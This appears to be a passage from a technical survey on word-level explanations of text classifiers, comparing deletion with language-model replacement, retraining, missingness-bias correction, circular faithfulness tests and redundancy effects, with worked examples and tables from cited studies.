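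They regard the last result as the most reasonable, and most readers would agree that "film" indicates little about a review's sentiment. But the score for "film" nearly vanished because a different language model supplied the alternatives, not because the classifier changed. The reason may simply be that a model trained on reviews assigns "film" a high probability. People who want explanations to be true to the model will see this as a flaw, while those who want them to be true to the data will think the method is working as it should, since a word carries less information in a collection of texts where everyone uses it.

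Replacement gets riskier as more words go missing. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the classifier was regularly more than 10 points less accurate with replacement than with the best way of removing tokens. They interpret a fall in accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, which is doubtful here. If a language model replaces "dull" with "great", the classifier may get the review wrong because the new text is favorable. The result is still a reason to be careful about filling many gaps at once, when few of the original words remain to guide the language model.

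### Repairing the classifier instead of the text

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. For every training input, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, and has the original label. They call this counterfactual training.

In theory, training the classifier on reviews with words deleted leads to the same quantity as replacement. Suppose that deletion turns many training reviews, some favorable and some hostile, into "the film is not". The classifier minimizes its average loss by outputting the share that were favorable. That share equals the average probability of a favorable review over all the words that could have filled the gap, weighted by how often each occurs, which is what the replacement formula estimates. Replacement calculates this average with a language model for each explanation,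 while training on deletions teaches the classifier to output it directly. A deletion score from such a classifier would then measure the information lost with the word.

Counterfactual training reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On SNLI, it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced inputs and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens. Hase and colleagues recommend deletion, among other methods, after such training, so they object to using it on classifiers that haven't been trained for it. However, they remove at least half the tokens from the copies used in training, which is a much larger change than deleting one word in twenty from a review.

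The training also made it harder to keep a model confident with only a few words. On SNLI, a random search looked for the best 5% to 50% of tokens to keep. The subsets it found for ordinary models left them, on average, 1.5 points more confident than the full input did, while the best subsets for the retrained models left them 15.4 points less confident. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that ordinary models can be very confident even when almost all of the input has been removed.

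Feng and colleagues had tried a different kind of retraining, rewarding the model for being as uncertain as possible on its own nonsensical reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average length of fully reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 words to 4.97. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's accuracy on reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. In a two-class sentiment classifier, this retraining would push predictions for such fragments towards 0.5, while counterfactual training pushes them towards the share of matching reviews that are positive.

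Either way, the developer ends up explaining a new classifier. This is fine if the new classifier will be used, but it doesn't explain one that is already running or that belongs to somebody else.

### Correcting the outputs for missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic distortion in a model's predictions caused by how a method removes parts of the input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied it in image models, where blacking out pixels can itself affect the result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) extends the work to text and tables, and proposes a calibration method that changes neither the text nor the classifier.

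They measure the bias by how far random removal shifts the classes that a model predicts. Let p(c) be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share after removing each part of the input at random with a fixed probability. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

Σ q(c) log(q(c)/p(c)), summed over the classes.

If a sentiment classifier calls half of all complete reviews positive but only 20% of the reduced ones, the bias is 0.19. If the two shares are equal, the bias is zero.

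This is a rough measure. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model could change its prediction on many reviews and still show no bias. A shift can also be reasonable. If 60% of reviews are positive, "positive" is the best guess for any review with no informative words left. A classifier that guessed this way on nearly empty reviews would have a bias of 0.51 even though its guesses were reasonable.

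To correct the bias, Sridhar and colleagues add one linear layer after the model that multiplies the raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the layer so that, when part of the input is missing, the corrected output matches the class the model predicted for the complete input. With two classes, the layer has six numbers to fit, and the fitting problem is convex, so any minimum the training finds is the best possible. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing input.

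The language tests used Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced each removed word with an artificial one. This gave a bias of 0.16 on MedQA and 0.19 on MedMCQA. Deleting the words instead gave 0.15 and 0.26, so deletion wasn't reliably better. The correction reduced the bias with the artificial word to 0.001 and 0.009, while fine-tuning the model on reduced inputs left it at 0.17 and 0.15.

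None of this involved sentiment, and a smaller bias doesn't necessarily mean better explanations. Sridhar and colleagues measured an improvement in explanations only on brain scans. For text, they show one medical question where GPT-4o mini's corrected explanation gives more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a relevant symptom. They say experts would need to check whether such changes are real improvements.

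The correction is also limited for a two-class sentiment classifier. If it uses only the log-odds, it multiplies them by one constant and adds another. Every text with one word missing gets the same adjustment, so as long as the multiplier is positive, the correction can change the size and sign of the words' scores but not their ranking within a sentence. This can fix the invented classifier in which the unknown-word token subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds, because adding 0.5 back restores every score. But it can't help the classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative, because "a" and "masterpiece" would still have the same score as each other. Replacement would separate them, since "it's the masterpiece" is still praise and "it's a failure" is not.

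## Does natural replacement give better scores?

Replacing a word avoids the broken text that deletion leaves behind, but *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that it gives better scores. Kim and colleagues had reported that it did, but they compared replacement only with methods that put a padding token or the unknown-word token in the gap. *Double Trouble* repeated the comparison and added plain deletion.

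They explained BERT classifiers trained on three datasets. The classifiers were 92.7% accurate on SST-2, 90.9% on e-SNLI and 69.1% on MultiRC. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI, people highlighted the words that justify each label. MultiRC consists of questions about paragraphs and has about 300 tokens per example. All the scores were in log-odds. To save time, they averaged the replacement method over BERT's ten most likely words for each gap instead of the hundreds that Kim and colleagues had used.

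### Tests that resemble the method they judge

Kim and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words, one after another, with BERT's top suggestion. If the ranking is good, the probability of the predicted class should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Pham and colleagues later ran both this test and the more common version, which deletes the highest-scoring words until a fifth of the words are gone.

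| Dataset and test | Replacement | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deleting words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, replacing words | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, deleting words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, replacing words | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

Each method scores best when the test changes words the same way the method does, by deletion or by replacement. On SST-2, each ranks first in its own test and last in the other. The order of the two methods on SST-2 still reverses between tests when RoBERTa supplies the replacements instead of BERT. Deletion has the larger lead in its own test, but the two leads are not comparable because BERT's top suggestion is often the original word. Putting that word back would change nothing, which would shrink every gap in the replacement test.

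Such tests are circular, as the classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative shows. Deletion gives "a" in "it's a masterpiece" as high a score as "masterpiece". If the test also deletes "a", it produces the same large drop, and the score is counted as correct. If the test replaces "a" with "the", nothing changes, and the same score is counted as a mistake. Each test repeats the operation that produced one of the two sets of scores, so neither can show which set is better.

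Pham and colleagues point out that two widely used measures have the same bias. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring words are missing, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. Both are usually computed by deleting words, so they favor scores that also come from deleting words.

### Retraining, human highlights and random weights

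One way to avoid the problem is to train a new classifier on the shortened texts, so that they are no longer out-of-distribution. Pham and colleagues scored every word in the SST-2 training and development sets, removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of each text, trained five new classifiers, and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy is better here because it suggests the removed words carried more of the information about the label. They also ran a version in which BERT filled the gaps.

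| Words removed | Deletion | Replacement | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, gaps closed | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 |
| 20%, gaps closed | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 |
| 30%, gaps closed | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 |
| 10%, gaps filled by BERT | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 |
| 20%, gaps filled by BERT | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 |
| 30%, gaps filled by BERT | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 |

Both methods are far better than chance at finding informative words, but they differ so little from each other that the comparison is best treated as a tie. Deletion is significantly better only in the top row (p = 0.037), and six independent comparisons would produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time even if the methods were equally good.

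Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new classifiers are trained on text without the removed words, so their accuracy measures how much information about the label remains in that text, which may have little to do with what the original classifier used. When Li and colleagues removed the dominant dimension of their word vectors and retrained, the new network relied on a different dimension.

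Removing words may even reveal the label. If a favorable review loses all its praise, only its criticism remains, and a new classifier could learn that mild criticism goes with the label "positive". Pham and colleagues tested LIME in the same way, and accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when the share of removed words went from 20% to 30%. Removing more words cannot add information about the review's content, but it might have given the classifier this kind of clue to the label.

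Deletion agrees better with human highlights than replacement does. For SST, Pham and colleagues treated words as important if they belonged to a short phrase that people had rated clearly positive or negative. They divided the number of words that both the method and the people picked by the number that either picked. Deletion scored 0.2756 and replacement scored 0.2377. In "Mr. Tsai is a very original artist in his medium", part of a favorable review, the overlap was 0.80 for deletion and 0.17 for replacement.

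Replacement was more precise on SST, however. People had highlighted 51% of the words it picked, compared with 48% for deletion, but it found only 52% of the words people had highlighted, compared with 61% for deletion. Replacement picked fewer words, 30% of each text, against 40% for deletion and 37% for people. The difference was greatest on MultiRC, where replacement picked 6% of the tokens and people highlighted 16%. These comparisons with human highlights don't measure faithfulness.

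The last of the six measures tests whether an explanation changes when the classifier does, as it should. Pham and colleagues gave the final layer new random weights and scored the words again. On SST-2, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of the replacement scores. They count the higher figure as better, which is doubtful. If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, roughly half would change sign. The layers below the random one probably still separated praise from criticism, and a random layer that happened to swap the two labels would reverse almost every score. With only three classifiers per dataset, luck could explain much of the difference.

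The scores also changed less in size with replacement (0.31 on average, against 0.46), but they were already smaller. Pham and colleagues attribute this to how replacement treats predictable words.

### Why predictable words score low

A language model that fills the gap can put the original word back. Let q be the likelihood it gives to that word, f(x) the classifier's output on the original text, and g the classifier's average output with the other fillers, weighted by their likelihoods. The average over all fillers, including the original word, is

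q f(x) + (1 − q) g.

The replacement score is f(x) minus this average, which simplifies to

(1 − q)(f(x) − g).

The difference f(x) − g measures how much the original word matters compared with its alternatives. Replacement multiplies this difference by 1 − q, which comes entirely from the language model.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.80 for "the film is not bad", and we replace "not" with words drawn from a language model. If the language model gives "not" a likelihood of 0.4 and the classifier's output averages 0.04 over the other fillers, the average over all fillers is 0.344, so "not" scores 0.80 − 0.344 = 0.456. Plain deletion gives it 0.75. The table shows what happens with other language models if g stays the same.

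| Likelihood of "not" | Average output | Score in probability | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 2.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.344 | 0.456 | 2.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The score approaches zero as the likelihood approaches 1, even though the classifier is the same in every row and depends on "not" just as much.

Words that BERT can guess from context are common. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top guess was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, where the longer text provides more context. For words that people had highlighted, the rates were 41%, 43% and 69%. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86. In one favorable review, which calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 and "stone" 0.976. Both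 words score near zero because each is easy to guess from the other.

Pham and colleagues calculate that a likelihood of 0.81 limits a word's score to 0.19. This is true for probabilities, because f(x) − g can't be more than 1. But their experiments use log-odds, which have no such limit. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.999 on the original text and 0.01 on average with the other fillers. A word with a likelihood of 0.81 then scores 0.19 in probability but 5.4 in natural log-odds. The log-odds score is still large, though it is less than half of the 11.5 the word would score if the language model never suggested it.

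Even "stepping" would score about 3 if replacing it with BERT's next suggestions, "rolling" and "casting", reversed such a classifier's verdict. Its near-zero score is therefore probably also due to these words making little difference to the output. The objection is strongest for words that BERT guesses almost with certainty, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", to which it assigns a likelihood of 0.9997. In the confident classifier, "hot" would score only 0.26.

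### Does deleting one word do much harm?

Pham and colleagues also argue that replacement solves a minor problem. Deleting a single word lowered accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on SST, 4.92 on e-SNLI and 1.10 on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues say there is little need for more natural text if classifiers still do nearly as well on the shortened text.

The figures rule out the worst case, in which deleting one word reduces the classifier to chance accuracy. But accuracy depends only on whether the predicted probability is on the correct side of 0.5, while deletion scores depend on how far the prediction moves. Suppose a classifier gives a favorable review log-odds of 4, and broken grammar lowers the log-odds by 2. Deleting "the" breaks the grammar, so the log-odds fall to 2 and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The label stays correct and accuracy does not change, but "the" scores +2.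 If "charming" contributes 1 and deleting it leaves the grammar intact, it scores only +1, so the explanation ranks "the" above "charming".

In Kim and colleagues' comma example, the log-odds fell sharply but the review kept its label, so accuracy would not reflect the change. A more direct check would measure how much the output changes after deleting words that carry no opinion.

Replacing one word lowered SST accuracy by 2.20 points, less than deleting it did. But BERT's success at guessing suggests that it put the original word back about half the time. If so, half of the "replaced" texts were unchanged, and accuracy on the others fell by about 4.3 points, a larger drop than deletion causes. This wouldn't prove that replacement does more damage, because the words BERT fails to guess are probably more informative than the rest, and because a replacement can reverse a review's meaning.

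### The defence of replacement

When the rest of a sentence makes a word nearly certain, the word's score under replacement can be close to zero whether or not the classifier reacts to it. Supporters of replacement can argue that this is not a flaw, because such a word adds almost no information. For example, a reader who sees "a good ___ stone for director Sprecher" learns very little from being told that the missing word is "stepping". But the score doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to "stepping".

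Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure a word's information in this sense. They score each word of a prompt by comparing the probability of the model's response to the full prompt with its probability when that word could have been anything:

score = log [P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with the word unknown)].

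The language model that wrote the response also supplies the likelihoods of the alternatives, so the score does not depend on a second model. In tests on eight models and seven prompts, words that scored near zero mostly had few plausible alternatives. Shilpika and colleagues interpret these as words that the context already implies. If a word scores near zero but has many plausible alternatives, they interpret it as noise that neither the context nor the response depends on. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the replacement score alone, but they can if they also see the number of alternatives.

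Another response is to leave the original word out of the average. The score is then f(x) − g, which gives "not" 0.76 in the example and no longer shrinks as the word becomes more predictable. Pham and colleagues reject this because the other fillers of a highly predictable gap have almost no likelihood, and using them would bring back the unnatural text that replacement was meant to avoid. This objection is strong for "hot air balloons" but weak for a word with a likelihood of 0.4, whose alternatives are ordinary. Replacing "stepping stone" as a unit may be better, since neither word would then make the other predictable. Pham and colleagues also suggest that replacement may be more useful for phrases.

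They also did not test the best version of replacement. The shortcut of using only the ten most likely words covers 81% of the total likelihood on average on SST-2, and its scores had an average correlation of only 0.72 with scores from the fuller version. In the sentence "unfortunately, it's not silly fun unless you enjoy really bad movies", "fun" scored 0.76 with the fuller version and almost zero with the shortcut. On average the two did about equally well in the deletion and replacement tests, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the overall result. However, the fillers for single words came from a standard BERT model, whereas Kim and colleagues got their most reasonable explanations after training BERT further on SST-2.

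The best evidence for replacement comes from the same study. LIME removes about half the words of a text at a time, which damages the text far more than removing one. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps, LIME's scores did better in all nine retraining comparisons. With 20% of the words removed, for example, the retrained classifiers' accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary LIME (lower is better). Agreement with human highlights did not improve (0.317 against 0.319), even after they trained BERT further on SST-2. Natural text therefore seems to help when many words are missing, but the evidence comes from retraining tests, which have the weaknesses described above.

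### Newer tests for language models

Recent tests are better, but many still evaluate scores with an operation that resembles one of the methods being compared. Shilpika and colleagues report that their replacement scores usually do about as well as, or better than, five other methods, including LIME and occlusion. However, their "deletion" test replaces words instead of deleting them, so their result has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' original claim. The comparison also used only seven prompts.

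In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and run each test twice, once with the other words deleted and once with them replaced by words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that suggest a label. To compare the results with chance, they repeat both versions with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's "win rate" is the share of random selections that it beats at preserving the original prediction.

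The worked example is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the chosen words. The explanation's win rate is 92% when the other words are missing and 68% when random words fill the gaps, as in "gorgeous a seductive an".

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. They examined explanations based on gradients and on attention weights. In 5 of 28 attention comparisons, switching between deleting and filling moved the win rate across 55%, above which they count it as evidence of faithfulness. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate was 86.4% with deleting and 42.6% with filling. Deleting usually gave higher win rates than filling on short texts but lower ones on IMDB. They suggest that deleting most of a long review damages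 the text especially badly.

The random selections provide a baseline that Pham and colleagues' deletion tests lack. Removing almost any set of words lowers a prediction, so a large fall proves little unless it is compared with the fall from removing random words. In 18 of 56 comparisons that deleted words, the explanations did worse than random selections. Even with this baseline, a test that deletes words would give deletion scores an advantage over replacement scores, though both could beat chance.

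Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both tests, trusting results where the two agree, and treating disagreement as uncertainty. By that rule, Pham and colleagues' results on SST-2 leave the question open, since each method scored better only on its own test. Even agreement would not settle it completely, because text like "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than text with missing words, and both tests could mislead in the same direction. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between win rates and agreement with human highlights on e-SNLI, which is another reason not to count deletion's better overlap with human highlights as evidence of faithfulness.

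Other researchers have made the removal less abrupt. *Noiser* (2025) evaluates explanations by randomly masking parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's score, so the test uses every word's score, not just those of the top few. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a related test, which uses each word's score as the probability of keeping it. Methods with higher average scores keep more of the text and do better for that reason alone. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for preserving the prediction, while a method called Value Zeroing kept 8 words and got 0.032. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

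Their correction makes the test fairer but does not remove the circularity. Value Zeroing scores a word by setting its representation inside the model to zero, and the test also sets word vectors to zero. ReAGent scores a word by replacing it with suggestions from RoBERTa. On SST-2, Value Zeroing got 0.594 and 0.474 on the two main models for preserving the prediction, while ReAGent got 0.562 and 0.324, barely more than random scores (0.549 and 0.317). Value Zeroing's higher results might mean that zeroing gives more faithful scores, or only that the test works in a similar way. ReAGent also ran with reduced settings to save computing time. When the test removed the high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores beat both methods on both models, so we can learn little about either method from that version.

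In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that no single test is right for every explanation. They prove that common tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the right test depends on what an explanation is meant to show about the model. If a deletion score is meant to show only that the output changes when a word is deleted, then deleting words is a proper way to check it. Likewise, replacing words is a proper way to check a replacement score. Neither test can establish which of these a user needs to know. Sarpong and Commey point out a similarly trivial result for another test. A method designed so that its scores add up to the change in output will always pass a test of whether they do.

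Tests with a known answer come closest to removing the circularity. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a controlled setting in which words and their positions should not help the model predict the class. If a method still consistently scores certain words or positions higher, the method itself is probably the cause. A similar design could test Pham and colleagues' main objection. A developer could train a classifier on texts whose label depends on one word, and place that word where a language model can almost always guess it. Deletion should give the word a high score and replacement a score near zero, and the developer would know that the classifier relied on it.

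## Why redundant words each score near zero

If a developer tested deletion by planting a word that decides the classifier's output, deletion would pass only if that word appeared once per text. If it appeared twice, deleting either copy would leave the other in place, so the output would not change and both copies would score zero. Few reviews repeat a word this way, but many make the same point in several ways, and a classifier may need to find it only once.

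In saturation, deleting one of several words that support the same prediction hardly changes the output, because the remaining words are enough. This may happen because the probability scale is too flat to show a change inside the classifier, or because the deletion caused no change there.

### A flat scale and a redundant word

Suppose a review contains three words of praise, "superb", "witty" and "moving". An additive classifier starts from log-odds of 0 and adds 3 for each of them. An "any-praise" classifier gives log-odds of 3 if the review contains at least one word of praise and −2 if it contains none.

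| Words of praise left | Additive: log-odds | Additive: probability | Any-praise: log-odds | Any-praise: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.9999 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9975 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.119 |

In the additive classifier, deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.9975, a score of 0.002. The other two words score the same. The three scores add up to 0.007, although deleting all three words lowers the probability by 0.5. Measured in log-odds, each word scores 3, which is exactly what it contributes.

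In the any-praise classifier, each word scores exactly zero in both probability and log-odds, although deleting all three would lower the probability from 0.953 to 0.119. Changing the scale fixes flattening but not redundancy, because the classifier outputs the same number with and without "superb", and any formula gives equal results for equal numbers.

A score of exactly zero doesn't prove that a word is redundant, because rounding can also produce a zero. If a program rounds probabilities to one decimal place, the additive classifier's 0.9999, 0.9975 and 0.953 all become 1.0, and each word of praise scores exactly zero.

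Dividing each score by the total for the sentence, as Wallace and colleagues do for their heat maps, can hide both problems. The additive classifier's three tiny scores become a third each, so they no longer look small. The any-praise classifier's scores add up to zero, so the division is impossible. But if this classifier also added 0.1 to the log-odds for the word "the", then "the" would be the only word with a score above zero, and the heat map of a rave review would show it with a score of 1 and every other word with 0.

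### How the interactions cancel

A word's deletion score is its own contribution plus every interaction involving it. Suppose a review has only two words of praise, "superb" and "witty", and the classifier outputs 1 if there is any praise and 0 otherwise. Each word alone contributes +1. Together they produce 1, not 2, so their interaction is −1, and each word's deletion score is 1 − 1 = 0.

The interaction between redundant words is negative, which cancels what each word contributes on its own and leaves its score near zero. The same arithmetic inflated the scores in "the film is not bad", where the interaction was positive.

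With three words of praise, each word has an effect of +1 on its own, takes part in two pairs with interactions of −1 each, and belongs to one group of three with an interaction of +1. Its score is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. With ten words, each word's score is the sum of 512 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, so it is also 0.

Real classifiers probably show partial cancellation more often than an exact zero. Suppose the log-odds are −2 with no words of praise, 2.5 with either one of two, and 3 with both. Each word adds 4.5 on its own, but the interaction between them is −4, so each scores only +0.5 when it alone is deleted. Deleting both lowers the log-odds by 5, ten times as much as deleting one.

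Flattening also appears as a negative interaction, but only when scores are measured in probability. For a review with two words of praise, each word alone contributes +0.453 under the additive classifier and the interaction is −0.408, so each word scores +0.045. The interaction is zero in log-odds.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) write in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that removing a feature may change the output a little or a lot, depending on whether the feature combines with the others "disjunctively or conjunctively". Either "superb" or "witty" is enough for a favorable verdict, so deleting one changes nothing. Deleting either word from "not bad" removes the praise, because it depends on both.

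### The two-input unit

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate saturation with a tiny network that has two inputs, i1 and i2, and the output

min(i1 + i2, 1).

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network in which a hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − i1 − i2) and the output is 1 minus that value. With inputs of 0 or 1, this is the any-praise rule for two words. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the hidden unit stays at 0 and the output stays at 1. They conclude that methods that change one input at a time may underestimate the importance of saturated features.

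The plain gradient fails here too. Once the sum exceeds 1, the output is flat, so the gradient is zero for both inputs, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero. In fact the gradient fails more often than deletion does. If both inputs are 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and both gradients are zero, but setting one input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.6. Deletion gives a score of exactly zero only when the remaining input is enough by itself. Redundancy is therefore a poor reason to prefer gradients. (DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares the input with a neutral reference. With both inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, it gives each input 0.5.)

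Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in a large image classifier. They raised the brightness of 30 photographs from black to normal and recorded the probability of the network's top class at normal brightness. The probability leveled off for every photograph, even when its final value was well below 1, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of normal brightness. The raw class scores, before the softmax function, and the network's intermediate layers also leveled off, so the softmax can't be the whole explanation.

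They also tested an LSTM that predicts the next word of a text. For 20 passages, they scaled the vectors of the first ten words from zero to full strength. The predicted probability was generally flat near full strength. They report only probabilities for this network, so the flatness could come from the probability scale or from redundant evidence.

Both experiments weaken all the evidence at once, whereas deletion removes one piece and leaves the rest intact. A flat curve shows that the network had more evidence than it needed, but any one piece might still be essential. For example, when the LSTM predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more", the gradient for "more" was almost zero (−0.0009). Deleting "more" would probably have changed the prediction a great deal, since little else in the phrase suggests "than".

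Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that gradients become flat only after a network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the boundary between classes. If they are right, better training won't remove the problem, and it will be worst for clear-cut reviews.

### Redundancy in sentiment classifiers

Wallace and colleagues mention a film review that expresses its praise "in four distinct ways". They say that leaving out one sentiment word hardly changes the review's conformity (the agreement among similar training examples) because the other three expressions still support the same representation inside the network.

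Wallace and colleagues make this point about conformity, though people sometimes read it as a remark about deletion in general. Conformity can't exceed 100%, so if all the similar examples are favorable both before and after "superb" is deleted from the review, the word scores zero. In their view, ordinary deletion finds more of the relevant words because it responds to every change in the input. The same review could therefore produce scores like those of the any-praise classifier when they measure conformity, and like those of the additive classifier when they measure the network's own output. They don't report how often such reviews occur.

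Deletion scores have a further problem when a language model states its confidence as text. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to label 100 SST sentences. They had no access to the underlying probabilities, so they also asked it to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The answers were mostly round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. When ChatGPT explained before giving its verdict, 82.6% of words had a deletion score of exactly zero, compared with 54.5% when it gave the verdict first.

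Huang and colleagues suggest that the model either infers the missing word and treats the gap as a typing error, or has learned from people to overlook such errors. Both are plausible, but rounding also matters. If the model only ever outputs 0.8 or 0.9, a change from 0.90 to 0.88 shows up as zero. The share of zeros also differed greatly between two prompts that used the same sentences, so neither figure can be used to estimate how many words in SST are redundant.

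One of their examples does look like redundancy. They shortened "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" step by step. ChatGPT's confidence was 0.9 with and without "ever", and it fell to 0.8 when they removed "greatest". It stayed at 0.8 when only "One of the, movies" remained, which contains no praise, and dropped to 0.5 only when they removed "One". A person who reads "one of the movies" in a review can guess that a compliment is missing, and ChatGPT's score may reflect the same inference. In that case, "greatest" was partly redundant because the phrase around it implied praise, even though the sentence had no second word of praise.

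The effect is weaker in classifiers trained for the task. Deleting the word with the highest deletion score reversed ChatGPT's classification in 18% of sentences with one prompt and 14% with the other. Huang and colleagues cite an average of about 25% for a RoBERTa classifier, whose probabilities change much more gradually than ChatGPT's as words are deleted.

### Experiments that add copies on purpose

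Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested whether an explanation method would spread credit over several versions of the same information. They gave GPT-2 questions with supporting passages, then duplicated, paraphrased or overlapped parts of the prompt. They compared explanations only where the model's answer stayed the same.

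Sengupta and colleagues ran 30 tests with overlapping passages to measure how much each method divided credit between the overlapping parts. Attention weights scored 0.84, while deleting one part at a time scored 0.01, the same as RISE, the method they propose. The two low scores are expected, since both methods measure what a passage adds when the rest of the prompt is present. When two passages overlap heavily, neither adds much to the other, so neither earns much credit to divide.

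Sengupta and colleagues nevertheless argue that deletion inflates repeated content, because every copy is one more thing to remove. That reasoning seems mistaken, since removing one copy matters less when another remains. A separate measure on 20 prompts with duplicated text does support their argument (0.73 for deletion-style methods against 0.50 for RISE, where lower is better), which is hard to reconcile with the 0.01. Both samples are small, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

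*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports larger effects and tests newer models. Yuan, Yao and colleagues asked models questions about long documents in which the same fact often appears more than once, for example in a chart and again in the text. They gave each model six pages, covered one location of the fact, and checked whether a previously correct answer was still correct. Then they covered every location they had found. Three of the models read images of the pages, and the fourth read plain text with a placeholder for each hidden line.

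| Model | Correct answers tested | Survive with one location hidden | Survive with all locations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

When the fact had only one known location, hiding that location left between 11% and 33% of answers correct. When the fact was repeated, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when one location was hidden but not when all were. In those cases, a single deletion would suggest that the passage didn't matter, although the answer depended on the information in it. Hiding random lines of the same total size had much less effect, so the amount of missing text doesn't explain the result.

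The experiment covers few answers, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that always contained a copy. Some answers also survived because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The experiment uses whole lines and factual questions rather than single words and sentiment, but it is the clearest demonstration that redundancy can hide a real dependence in a current model.

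### Why long reviews should suffer more

Longer texts are more likely to repeat a point. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if at least one sentence contains praise, and each sentence of a favorable review has a 30% chance of containing it. If a one-sentence review contains praise, deleting that sentence changes the output. Among three-sentence reviews with some praise, 67% have only one such sentence, but among ten-sentence reviews, only 12% do. In the rest, deleting any one sentence of praise leaves the output unchanged, so each scores zero.

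The probability curve also gets flatter as words of praise accumulate. If ten of them each add 3 to the log-odds, the total is 30, and deleting one lowers the probability by about two trillionths.

The effect may be smaller in practice because long reviews often mix praise with criticism, which keeps the log-odds closer to zero, where the probability curve is steep. Low scores in long texts can also come from dilution. A classifier that averages its word vectors gives each word of a 300-word review a fifteenth of the weight it would have in a 20-word sentence, which would lower a word's score even if nothing else in the review repeated it.

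The available measurements are indirect. In Pham and colleagues' tests, deleting one word lowered accuracy less on the long texts of MultiRC than on SST. This fits the prediction, but the tasks differ, and a word picked from a long text is less likely to matter even without redundancy.

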